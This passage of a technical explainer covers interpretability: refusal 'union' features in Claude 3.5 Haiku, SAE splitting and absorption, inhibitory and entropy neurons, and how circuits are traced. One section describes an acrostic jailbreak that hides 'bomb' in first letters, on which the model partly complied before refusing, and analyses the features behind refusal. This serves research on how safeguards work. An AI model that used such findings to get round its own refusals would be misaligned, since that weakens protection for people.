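The best-known candidate for a union feature in a large language model involves refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone. Lindsey and colleagues had to look beyond the attribution graph of a single prompt to see what such refusals share with other kinds. Their cross-layer transcoder also provides a prompt-independent estimate of how strongly each feature drives each of the others.

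They started from a feature that fires on harmful requests in general and followed these weights upstream to features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer security. These specific features fire mostly on the kind of text used in pretraining (a model's first and longest stage of training, on general text), and they can fire outside a conversation between a user and an assistant. The "harmful request" features fire on many kinds of harm, typically in a conversation where the user has asked for something harmful. The connections from the specific features to the general ones are positive, as a union requires.

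The researchers then followed the weights downstream to features for refusal. As a check, they made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features recurred in the prompts that the model refused, and these were strongly connected to each other. Their write vectors formed weak clusters with different meanings, and the researchers took this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no direction.

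They also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text. From these findings, they hypothesized that the union arises in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns about many separate kinds of harm. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns it into an assistant, then connects these to general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal.

The finding about pretraining text is weak evidence for the claim about fine-tuning. A dictionary learns features from the text it is trained on, and general text contains few assistants refusing requests, so the dictionary would lack refusal features even if the model already had them. Testing the claim would require running the model from before and after fine-tuning on the same conversations and checking whether the connections from specific harms to the general features are new.

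The evidence is better on what the individual cases are. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asks how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to comply before stopping. On the spelled-out word, they found only two active features that looked related to harmful requests or refusals, at about 30% and 10% of their maximum activation on a plain request. Switching on a "make a bomb" feature at that word, at ten times the activation it had later in the answer, activated "harmful request" features and could make the model refuse immediately. Features for the word "bomb" in general had much less effect. They could raise the probability of refusal to 6%, but could not make it the most likely outcome at any strength the researchers tried.

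A dangerous topic alone doesn't seem to be enough to activate the union features. Each case is already an AND of a topic and a request, and the "harmful request" features collect these combinations. The tenfold activation calls for some caution because it shows that the connection exists, but not that it is strong enough to matter at ordinary activations. The researchers also didn't test whether each kind of harm could activate the general features by itself.

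### Splitting and absorption in learned dictionaries

The dog-head neurons are part of InceptionV1 itself, while the "harmful request" features are part of a transcoder with 30 million features. What a transcoder learns depends on its size and training penalty as well as on the model, so a critic could say that the union exists only in the transcoder and not in the model.

Researchers know that the level of generality changes with the dictionary. A small SAE may have one feature for punctuation marks where a larger one has separate features for commas, periods and question marks. This is feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* writes it as

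θ ≈ θ_1 ∪ θ_2 ∪ ... ∪ θ_r

where each θ can be read as the set of inputs on which a learned feature fires, and the narrow sets hardly overlap. The broad feature is a union of the narrow ones in the sense of set theory, but they come from different dictionaries and no connections run between them. A researcher with the small dictionary might report that the model has a general punctuation feature, and a researcher with the large one might report that it has none. The model is the same in both cases.

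*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) cites an earlier finding that when an SAE is doubled in size, only a third of the larger SAE's features represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those of the smaller SAE, with fewer active features per input.

Splitting at least leaves features that are easy to recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". A classifier that used both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than one that used the better feature alone, and each further feature added less than 0.01. The pair can therefore be used together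 as a feature for "starts with L".

The same researchers found a worse problem, which they named feature absorption. Another SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a feature that seems to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) can read the first letter from the residual stream. A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its write vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along that direction.

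This is a consequence of how SAEs are trained, and the proof is short. Let f1 be the direction for "starts with S" and f2 the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. Whenever f2 is present, f1 is too. Consider a family of SAEs with a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

- The general feature reads f1 − δ f2 and writes f1.
- The narrow feature reads f2 and writes f2 + δ f1.

On the word "short", the input is f1 + f2. The general feature has activation 1 − δ and the narrow one has activation 1, so the SAE's output is

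(1 − δ) f1 + (f2 + δ f1) = f1 + f2

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. But the training penalty on total activation is, on average,

p11 (2 − δ) + p10

where p11 is the probability that both directions are present and p10 the probability that f1 is present alone. This falls as δ rises, so training pushes δ towards 1, where the general feature is silent on "short". In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, the parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. With these numbers, full absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 at no cost in accuracy.

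The proof does not penalize longer write vectors, but many SAEs fix their length at 1. Under that constraint, full absorption requires the narrow feature to have an activation of √2, still less than the total of 2 without absorption. The incentive also remains when the hierarchy is imperfect. In an experiment where the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 on inputs with both, compared with 1.00 on inputs with only the parent.

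The general feature's read vector is f1 − δ f2, so if an earlier feature writes the pure direction f2, the connection between them is −δ. Someone who reads the weights would wrongly conclude that "short" inhibits "starts with S". The dictionary would show a union with an exception and an inhibitory connection that enforces it, but the model has neither.

Absorption is common, at least for spelling. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for two other small models. They found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only when every general feature for the letter is inactive and a single narrow feature has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about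 the first letter to another position. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how a later benchmark avoids this problem by measuring each feature's contribution along the probe's direction, without ablation. The paper also gives an example closer to a union, in which a dictionary with features for "India" and "Asia" might learn the second one as "Asia except India". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

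None of this shows that dictionaries invent unions. For "short", the model has a general variable that the dictionary fails to show. Chanin and colleagues removed the component along the "starts with S" direction from the narrow feature's write vector and repeated their ablation. The feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer, so the model was using the general direction on the word where the general feature did not activate. The objection remains reasonable for categories that nobody has tested in this way.

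Some researchers have responded by changing the dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest has to reconstruct the model's activations without help from the rest, so its features must cover even the cases that have their own narrower features in the larger dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE with a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, both averaging 40 active features per token.

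| | Standard SAE (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The improvement is large and the loss of accuracy is small, although the nested training took about 50% longer. Another example, outside spelling, comes from a model that writes children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept a general feature for female words and also had narrower ones for "Lily" and "Sue". The researchers concluded that splitting and absorption are artifacts of a short-sighted training objective rather than a basic limit of SAEs.

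Other designs point the same way:

- *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption than a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, but about as much splitting.
- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds general and specific features into one dictionary and gets better reconstruction than a standard SAE, so generality need not cost accuracy.
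- *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that targets both problems. The condition it sets out for absorption pairs held in 88.1% of the 4,555 it examined.

Many of these comparisons use first letters, and the standard for saying that a feature represents a letter can be lenient. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents another dictionary with parent and child features, requires only an F1 score above 0.4.

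The nested objective of Matryoshka SAEs rewards any broad feature that helps a small dictionary reconstruct activations. A shared direction can do that even if no later layer uses it. Matryoshka SAEs therefore help with the problem of dictionaries breaking up real categories, but they do much less to show that a general feature is used by the model and isn't just a summary created by the dictionary.

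Zhang and colleagues worked out when such a summary pays. In their model of categories, suppose k members are present at once. If the dictionary has a feature for each member, it reconstructs the input perfectly and pays a penalty λ for each active feature, λk in total. If it has only the shared direction v, it pays λ once but loses the individual parts, which leaves an error of α²k. The shared direction is cheaper when

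λ > α² k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five. For a single member, the shared direction never wins. They also call this outcome "absorption", but here the category absorbs its members, while in the "short" example a member absorbs part of the category. So pressure for sparsity can create a general feature as well as damage one. The general feature it creates isn't a union by the definition used here, because it reads a shared direction and has no separate detectors behind it.

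The formula matched an exact calculation on artificial data in all 30 settings the researchers tried. For real dictionaries the evidence is less direct. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, they measured how much better the dictionary matched a category's shared direction than the directions of its members. On categories they had set aside in advance, this gap followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Randomly assembled categories did not show this pattern. The researchers chose this measure after finding that their preregistered one depended mostly on category size, so the main evidence is the result on the categories they had set aside. Adding the shared direction to the model's residual stream raised the category's logits, but adding a member's direction had the same median effect. The experiment shows that this group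 of directions matters to the model, but not that the model uses one general feature in particular.

Splitting could also explain the several dozen refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A large dictionary could split one refusal direction into many features that differ in topic, and their write vectors would then form weak clusters too. Lindsey and colleagues cite separate work in which the refusal directions form a cone rather than a single line. This counts against the explanation, but splitting could still account for some of the features. The general "harmful request" features are harder to attribute to splitting. Activating a "make a bomb" feature in the model activated them and could produce a refusal, so they correspond at least roughly to something the model uses.

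Absorption could still distort the boundaries of union features. A narrow feature for one kind of harm might include the "harmful request" direction in its own write vector, while the general feature stays inactive. The union would then seem to miss a case that the model handles correctly. Summing what all active features write along the general direction avoids this error. In the proof above, that sum is (1 − δ) + δ = 1 on the word "short", no matter how much of the general feature the narrow one has absorbed.

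## Inhibitory features: what it means to write against a logit

So far an inhibitory feature has been one whose firing lowers a logit. This needs tightening, because only the differences between logits affect the model's probabilities. Recall the direct logit effect of a feature with activation a and output vector v on a token with unembedding vector u_t, for a fixed normalisation divisor s:

d_t = a × (u_t · v) / s

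Then subtract the mean effect over all N tokens in the vocabulary:

r_t = d_t − (1/N) Σ d_w, with the sum over all tokens w

A feature is inhibitory for token t on a given input if r_t is negative. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from every u_t gives the same result, so a researcher can make the correction once, in the weights.

### Why the effect needs a baseline

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0.

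| Change | New logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| Lower the first by 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 42.2%, 42.2%, 15.5% |
| Raise the other two by 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 42.2%, 42.2%, 15.5% |
| Lower all three by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |

The second and third rows produce the same output, although the raw effects alone make the second look like a suppressor and the third like a promoter. Subtracting the mean gives −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33 in both rows, and correctly gives zero for every token in the last row.

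A negative r_t doesn't guarantee that the token's probability falls. For small changes, the logarithm of the probability changes by

d_t − Σ p_w d_w

so the baseline here is an average weighted by the model's current probabilities. Take the same three tokens and a feature with effects of −2, −1.2 and 0. The plain mean is −1.07, so the feature is slightly inhibitory for the second token (r = −0.13). But the new logits are 0, −0.2 and 0, and the second token's probability rises from 24.5% to 29.0%, because the feature lowers the leading token much more. The weighted baseline changes with every text, whereas the plain mean describes what the feature writes. It therefore makes sense to use the plain mean for the definition and to check separately what happens to the probability. Comparing two particular tokens, such as the right answer and its closest rival, needs no baseline at all.

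The size of r_t matters as well as its sign. In a stream of 768 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, so almost any feature will be slightly inhibitory for a large part of the vocabulary. The label is useful only where r_t is large compared with the feature's effects on other tokens, as it is for the Othello feature that writes almost exactly against A1.

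### Rivals and split vocabularies

A feature that only promotes one token also takes probability from the others. If a feature raises the second logit in the example by 1, the probabilities become 46.8%, 46.8% and 6.3%, and the first token loses almost 20 percentage points. The first token's r is −0.33 in this three-token vocabulary. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens it would be −0.00002, which is far too small to call the feature inhibitory.

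We can also tell the two cases apart by comparing the first token with the third, whose logit doesn't change in either case. Promoting the second token keeps the first 7.4 times as probable as the third, while lowering the first token's own logit by 1 would reduce that ratio to 2.7.

Some features push large parts of the vocabulary in opposite directions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in a replication of GPT-2-medium that raises the logits of tokens beginning with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't. Since a leading space usually marks a new word, the neuron affects whether the current word continues. We can't say whether such a neuron promotes one group or suppresses the other. A feature that raises 40% of the vocabulary by 1 and a feature that lowers the remaining 60% by 1 have the same effects relative to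 the vocabulary mean, 0.6 on the smaller group and −0.4 on the larger, so both inhibit the larger group.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One of them, in Pythia 410M, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves predictions closer to the token frequencies in the training text, which models tend to fall back on when they are uncertain, even though it lowers common tokens. The researchers' explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. So to know how a feature changes the prediction, we need to know what the other components have written as well as which logits the feature raises and lowers.

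### Cancelling an earlier output

A component may write against a logit only because it is clearing away something that an earlier component left in the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in a four-layer transformer. An attention head in the first layer writes a vector, and six of the eight heads in the third layer write in roughly the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of it. When the researchers deleted the first head's vector from the values that the later heads copy, but left it in the stream, 91% of the vector remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally. The later heads were therefore responding to what the first head had written.

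The first head's vector happens to line up with the unembedding vectors of a few tokens, including "bottom". On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this head favors "bottom" over "top" according to the formula. But the calculated effect stayed the same when the researchers fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead. The head wasn't using the cupboard sentence to predict "bottom", and the later heads weren't using it to suppress "bottom".

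By the definition, the later heads are inhibitory for "bottom". This correctly describes what they write but is misleading about their role, because their effect and the first head's largely cancel. Over a sample of training texts, the later heads canceled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the gap between the two most likely tokens. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching, which also captures effects through later layers.

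Suppression can depend on an earlier output without being a clean-up operation. The Othello feature may also offset earlier outputs, but those outputs depend on the board, so reducing them could usefully change the prediction. By contrast, the head in the four-layer model pushed "bottom" by a similar amount whatever the text was about.

### Gated neurons that change sign

As noted earlier, a gated neuron's effect on a logit also depends on the sign of its activation. With g for the gate vector and w for the second input vector, this activation is

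a = Swish(g · x) × (w · x)

Swish is close to ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.28. Suppose a neuron's output vector points towards the token "review". Its effect on that token then depends on both inputs:

| g · x | w · x | Activation | Logit of "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Rises |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Falls |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 | Falls a little |
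| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Rises a little |

Gerstner and Schütze describe how this could be useful. If the gate responds when "review" is a candidate and the second input responds when a verb is expected, the neuron raises the logit of "review" where a verb fits and lowers it elsewhere. The average effect over many texts might be close to zero, even though the neuron strongly changes the logit on most of them.

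They also point out that reversing the signs of both w and v doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. Two models could therefore compute the same function with opposite output vectors, and a researcher who read only those vectors would call one neuron a promoter and the other a suppressor. The simplest solution is to treat positive and negative activations as two separate features. Transcoder features don't need this, because their activations can't be negative. Ungated neurons such as GPT-2's need it much less, because their activation function dips only slightly below zero.

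### Entropy neurons

The last hard case concerns the divisor s, which the definition holds fixed. Let y_t be the dot product of u_t with the stream without the feature's contribution, let s_0 be the divisor without it, and let s be the divisor with it. The full change in the logit is

(y_t + a u_t · v) / s − y_t / s_0 = d_t + y_t (1/s − 1/s_0)

The first term on the right is the direct effect. The second comes from rescaling everything else in the stream, and it can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the fixed-divisor formula with the exact change for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. For the logit of the correct next token, the average gap was 49% of the average exact effect, so the formula is a fairly rough estimate for a single component.

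An entropy neuron has a first term that is almost zero for every token, so the second term accounts for most of its effect. The name refers to the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of their model. It had the 15th largest weights of any neuron, yet its direct effect varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. Training penalises large weights, so weights this large should be useful. When they fixed the neuron at higher activations, the divisor rose sharply and the output probabilities became more even, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed.

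If the divisor doubles, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. This is the same as raising the temperature, a setting that people use to make a model's output more varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that such a change always moves entropy in one direction. If we write the logits as βz, the entropy changes with β at a rate of

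−β Var(z)

where the variance is taken under the model's own probabilities. Increasing the divisor lowers β, so entropy rises unless all the logits are already equal.

Stolfo and colleagues explained how a neuron can add a large vector to the residual stream while writing almost nothing to the logits. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any token's logit. The model's entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. If the rest of the stream has length L and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length h, the final LayerNorm's divisor grows by a factor of √(1 + h²/L²). Doubling the divisor therefore takes a vector about 1.7 times as long as the rest of the stream.

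The sum also depends on what is already in the stream. If an earlier component has written the opposite vector, the neuron's output cancels some of it, which makes the stream vector shorter and the prediction more confident. This may explain two other observations by Gurnee and colleagues. They found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy, and they found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy.

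The evidence for the mechanism is strong. Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference to the effect on the model's loss. For the six entropy neurons, it made a large difference, leaving some with only a small fraction of their effect. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor. In the medium-sized model, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons but didn't disable them.

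Entropy neurons don't meet the definition of inhibitory, because r_t is close to zero for every token. They lower the probability of whichever token is most likely and raise the probability of unlikely tokens, but they don't target a specific token.

Entropy neurons seem to be a way of hedging. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. When they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its first-copy average during the second copy, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Its activity on repeated text depended on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar connection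 when models answer questions from a supplied text. Ablating the five strongest induction heads increased entropy overall but also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons. These heads therefore lower entropy overall while also activating neurons that raise it.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that removing entropy neurons sometimes changes which token comes first, which would never happen if these neurons only rescaled the logits. The experiments used prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and always took the most likely token. When 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 were set to their average activations, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's knowledge switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Of the answers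 that had come from the model's knowledge, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

Dividing every logit by the same positive number can't cause such a switch. So either the neurons have small direct effects that matter when two tokens are nearly tied, or the switch involves the fixed bias that some models add after the division. These neurons are therefore only approximately neutral between tokens. Tighidet and colleagues also selected neurons without requiring large weights, and in Llama-3-8B the ones they selected had smaller output vectors than other neurons. A neuron with a small output vector needs a high activation to change the divisor much.

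### Four things called inhibition

Tighidet and colleagues say that entropy neurons inhibit copying, because removing the neurons led to more of it. This is a claim about the model's behaviour, and it could be true even if the neurons wrote against no particular token. Much of the literature uses "inhibition" for one of four other things:

| Meaning | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A negative weight | Nothing until the earlier unit is active | A connection of −0.7 between two features |
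| Lowering a feature's activation | A unit inside the network | Left-facing dog-head neurons reducing the activity of right-facing ones |
| Lowering a logit | The score of a possible output | The Othello feature that lowers A1 |
| A researcher's intervention | Whatever the researcher chooses to turn down | Suppressing the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Confusing the sign of a weight into a feature with the sign of the feature's effect on a logit can reverse a conclusion. A negative weight into a feature that lowers the logit of "year" tends to raise that logit, because the two negative signs cancel. Turning a feature down also reverses the sign of its effect, so if this lowers the logit of "Austin", the feature was promoting "Austin", and if it raises the logit, the feature was inhibitory. The experimenter also has to specify how far to turn the feature down, because setting its activation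 to zero removes it completely, while setting it to its average removes only the part that varies with the input.

### The floor on a feature's activation

Lowering a feature also differs from lowering a logit because ReLU has a floor at zero. If a unit receives 2 of excitation, its output is zero whether it receives 3 of inhibition or 30, so the extra inhibition doesn't affect later layers. A logit has no floor, so lowering it from −5 to −6 changes the token's odds by the same factor as lowering it from 6 to 5.

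Researchers often study what excites a unit in an image classifier by looking at the images that activate it most. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) argues against studying inhibition through the images that push the unit furthest below zero, because ReLU discards how far below zero the unit is. In the first layer of InceptionV1, the most inhibiting images look like the most exciting ones with their colors reversed, but in later layers the two have no obvious relation. In an experiment, people could learn to predict the inhibiting images from the exciting ones for the first layer but not for later ones.

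Inhibition matters most when something else is exciting the unit. A banana detector might respond to smooth yellow curves, and a duck's bill has those too. Negative connections from duck features could keep the detector off. On a photograph of an empty road, the same connections would do nothing useful, because the detector would be off anyway.

### Maximally tense images

Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at once, which they call maximally tense images. They first estimate how much each unit h_i in an earlier layer contributes to the feature's activation f before ReLU:

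S_i = h_i × ∂f/∂h_i

The sum of the positive contributions is E⁺, and the total size of the negative ones is E⁻. The method makes sense only if E⁺ − E⁻ is close to f. To test this, the researchers took 20 class logits in several image classifiers and compared E⁺ − E⁻ with f over a standard set of test images. The two were almost perfectly correlated when the contributions came from most hidden layers, but they no longer matched when the contributions came from individual pixels. An image is maximally tense when E⁺ and E⁻ are both large and f is just below zero.

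One of their examples is a unit in InceptionV1 that detects curves at a particular angle. In some images, a curve in one place excites the unit and a curve in another inhibits it, and a heat map shows this clearly. In others, both effects come from the same place, so a heat map doesn't separate them. For these images, the researchers generate two new ones, one that exaggerates the exciting contributions and one that exaggerates the inhibiting contributions.

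They also arranged 10,000 images by the reasons they excite or inhibit a unit. One unit appeared to be a detector that responds negatively to smooth, low-frequency patterns. The arrangement suggests that its negative weights have a more limited role, which is to keep the unit's response moderate when an image contains both these patterns and things that excite it.

Superposition can produce the same mixture of excitation and inhibition for a different reason. The researchers trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of six separate inputs, which requires 12 hidden units to do exactly. With 12 units, each input affected only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6, the inputs had to share units, so each input also excited unrelated outputs, and negative weights cancelled most of that excitation. An image could therefore be "tense" for the curve detector without containing anything related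 to curves.

Tension can also be part of the function a network computes. The researchers trained networks to compute XOR. Even with enough units to keep everything separate, having both inputs on excited the output through an OR unit and inhibited it through an AND unit.

In a real classifier, we don't know in advance which kind we are looking at. Hamblin and colleagues reasoned that interference should affect many features at once. For 20 random units in each layer of InceptionV1, they collected the top images and measured what fraction were distinct. The most exciting images were almost all different in every layer. The tense images overlapped much more in the deeper layers, as predicted. This supports the superposition explanation, but a crowded photograph might also be tense for many units because it contains many objects.

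Removing the negative weights wouldn't answer the question either, because on a tense image the unit should then fire whether its excitation came from a duck's bill or from interference. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, note that half of the weights in a typical network are negative, and they tested their account of inhibition by cutting negative connections. A better test would be to describe the earlier layer with features that don't overlap and check whether the negative connections remain. Sparse dictionaries allow this only in part, since absorption can create negative connections that the model doesn't have.

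## How union and inhibitory features are identified in a circuit

Calling a feature a union means claiming that it fires mainly on the category (precision), that it fires on every case in the category (coverage), and that separate earlier detectors make it fire on the different cases. Coverage has to be measured separately for each case. Suppose a category has four cases, and we test a feature on 250 inputs of each and 1,000 inputs from outside the category.

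| Inputs | Number tested | Feature fires on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 250 | 240 | 96% |
| Case 2 | 250 | 235 | 94% |
| Case 3 | 250 | 245 | 98% |
| Case 4 | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Outside the category | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |

The feature fires 800 times, 730 of them on the category, so its precision is 91%, its coverage is 73% and its F1 is 0.81. These figures don't show that it detects three cases well and misses the fourth. A noisy detector of the whole category, firing on 73% of the inputs in every case, would have the same figures.

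The precision figure also depends on the mix of inputs. Half of the test inputs belong to the category. If only 1% of ordinary text does, the same feature has a precision of about 10% there, because its 7% false-alarm rate applies to the other 99% of the text. The feature's failure to fire on case 4 may also come from the dictionary, since absorption leaves gaps like this. Before concluding that the model treats case 4 differently, we should check whether a narrower feature fires there and writes along the same direction.

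We can test for separate detectors by cutting the connection from each one in turn, as with the two dog-head pathways. If the detectors are separate, each cut should remove the response to one case and leave the responses to the others roughly unchanged.

Sometimes arithmetic alone shows that intermediate detectors must exist. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires when two numbers add up to 5. Suppose its input, after subtracting the threshold, is g(a) + h(b), with one contribution from each number. If it fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) are both positive. Their total equals

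[g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

so at least one of these brackets is positive too, and the feature also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature that adds up separate signals for the two numbers therefore can't detect "the sum is 5". It needs earlier features for particular pairs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found that features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for pairs such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and "ends in 7 plus ends in 8". They could also run all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which shows exactly where each feature fires. Few categories in ordinary language allow this.

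### Testing for inhibition

Three tests help show whether a feature inhibits a token. First, the feature's direct effect on the token's logit should be negative relative to its average effect over the vocabulary. Second, ablating the feature should raise the token's logit relative to the others. Third, the effect should hold at the activations the feature has on ordinary inputs.

The first two tests measure different effects, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines as direct and total. A component's direct effect is the change in the output when that component is altered and all others are held at their original values. Its total effect is the change when later components can respond, as in an ordinary ablation. A feature can have a large negative direct effect on "year" but a small total effect, because later layers offset it. Another feature might have no negative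 direct effect on "year" but still lower the output for "year" by activating an inhibitory feature in a later layer.

The third test is necessary because researchers often change a feature's activation by more than would ever occur in the model's normal operation. Ameisen and colleagues usually set the activation to the negative of its original value. A transcoder feature can't have a negative activation, so this removes the feature's contribution and adds its opposite. If an inhibitory feature has a direct effect of −0.6, zeroing it raises the logit by 0.6, while reversing it raises the logit by 1.2, before later layers respond. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. These methods are reasonable for checking that a connection exists, but they overstate how much it matters.

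Researchers can get a better estimate by randomly sampling texts on which the feature fires, setting its activation to zero, and recording the change in the token's logit for each text. Recording the token's probability also helps, because a feature that lowers the logit of "year" only where "year" already had a one-in-a-million chance is inhibitory but makes no practical difference.

### What each method can show

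Researchers mostly use five methods to find such features, and none of them covers all of these tests.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | The inputs on which a feature fires most strongly | Weak or missing cases, and the whole write side |
| Reading the decoder through the unembedding | The logits a feature raises or lowers directly | Effects through later layers |
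| Attribution graph | How active features affect each other and the output on one prompt | Inactive features, and how attention patterns form |
| Tracing by weights alone | Every possible connection, whether or not the features are active | Whether the connection matters on real text |
| Ablation and patching | What changes in the model itself | Redundant causes, and effects that later components offset |

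Researchers usually start with a feature's top-activating examples, but these are a poor test of how many cases the feature covers. In the invented example above, the strongest 20 could all come from case 3. Ameisen and colleagues tested coverage for one output by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and features from larger transcoders tended to be less general. Someone reading only the top examples might have labelled any of these features "say during". Even in arithmetic, the researchers at first thought that one feature detected every sum ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

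Researchers group related features by hand into supernodes. A supernode counts as active when any of its members is active, so it behaves like a union. But because the researcher chose the grouping, a supernode called "say during" doesn't show that the model has a single variable for saying "during". To show that, we would need to find something later in the model that responds in the same way to all the members.

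The decoder is better for finding inhibitory features, as long as one reads both the top and bottom of the token ranking. It is least informative for features in early and middle layers, which mostly act through other features.

### Features missing from an attribution graph

An attribution graph can show an active inhibitory feature. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and found basketball features with positive edges to the logit of "basketball" and negative edges to that of "football". Inhibition is harder to identify when one feature inhibits another. Suppose feature C lowers the logit of "year", and feature D can inhibit C. C's other inputs add up to 4 and its threshold is 1, so its activation is 3 unless D inhibits it.

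| Contribution from D | C's activation | What the graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (D is off) | 3 | C, with a negative edge to "year" |
| −2 | 1 | C and D, with a negative edge between them |
| −5 | 0 | D, but neither C nor the edge between them |

The graph therefore shows inhibition only when it is partial. In the last row, D has made "year" more likely by turning C off, but no path in the graph shows this effect. The edges into a logit show only what active features write, so an inactive feature has no edge, even if the model gave its answer because that feature was off.

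Adding every inactive feature to the graph isn't practical, because the dictionary has tens of millions of them and the graphs are readable only because few features are active. If a researcher already suspects C, they can add it and calculate the edges into it. Otherwise, they need to compare the original prompt with one on which C is active. Ameisen and colleagues used this approach with prompts about known and unknown people, and expected many future studies to need it. It works only if the researcher happens to choose a second prompt that activates C. Ameisen and colleagues also suggested looking for inactive features that would become active after a single ablation. This would rely less on guesswork, but it would miss a feature if either of two inhibitors were enough to keep it inactive.

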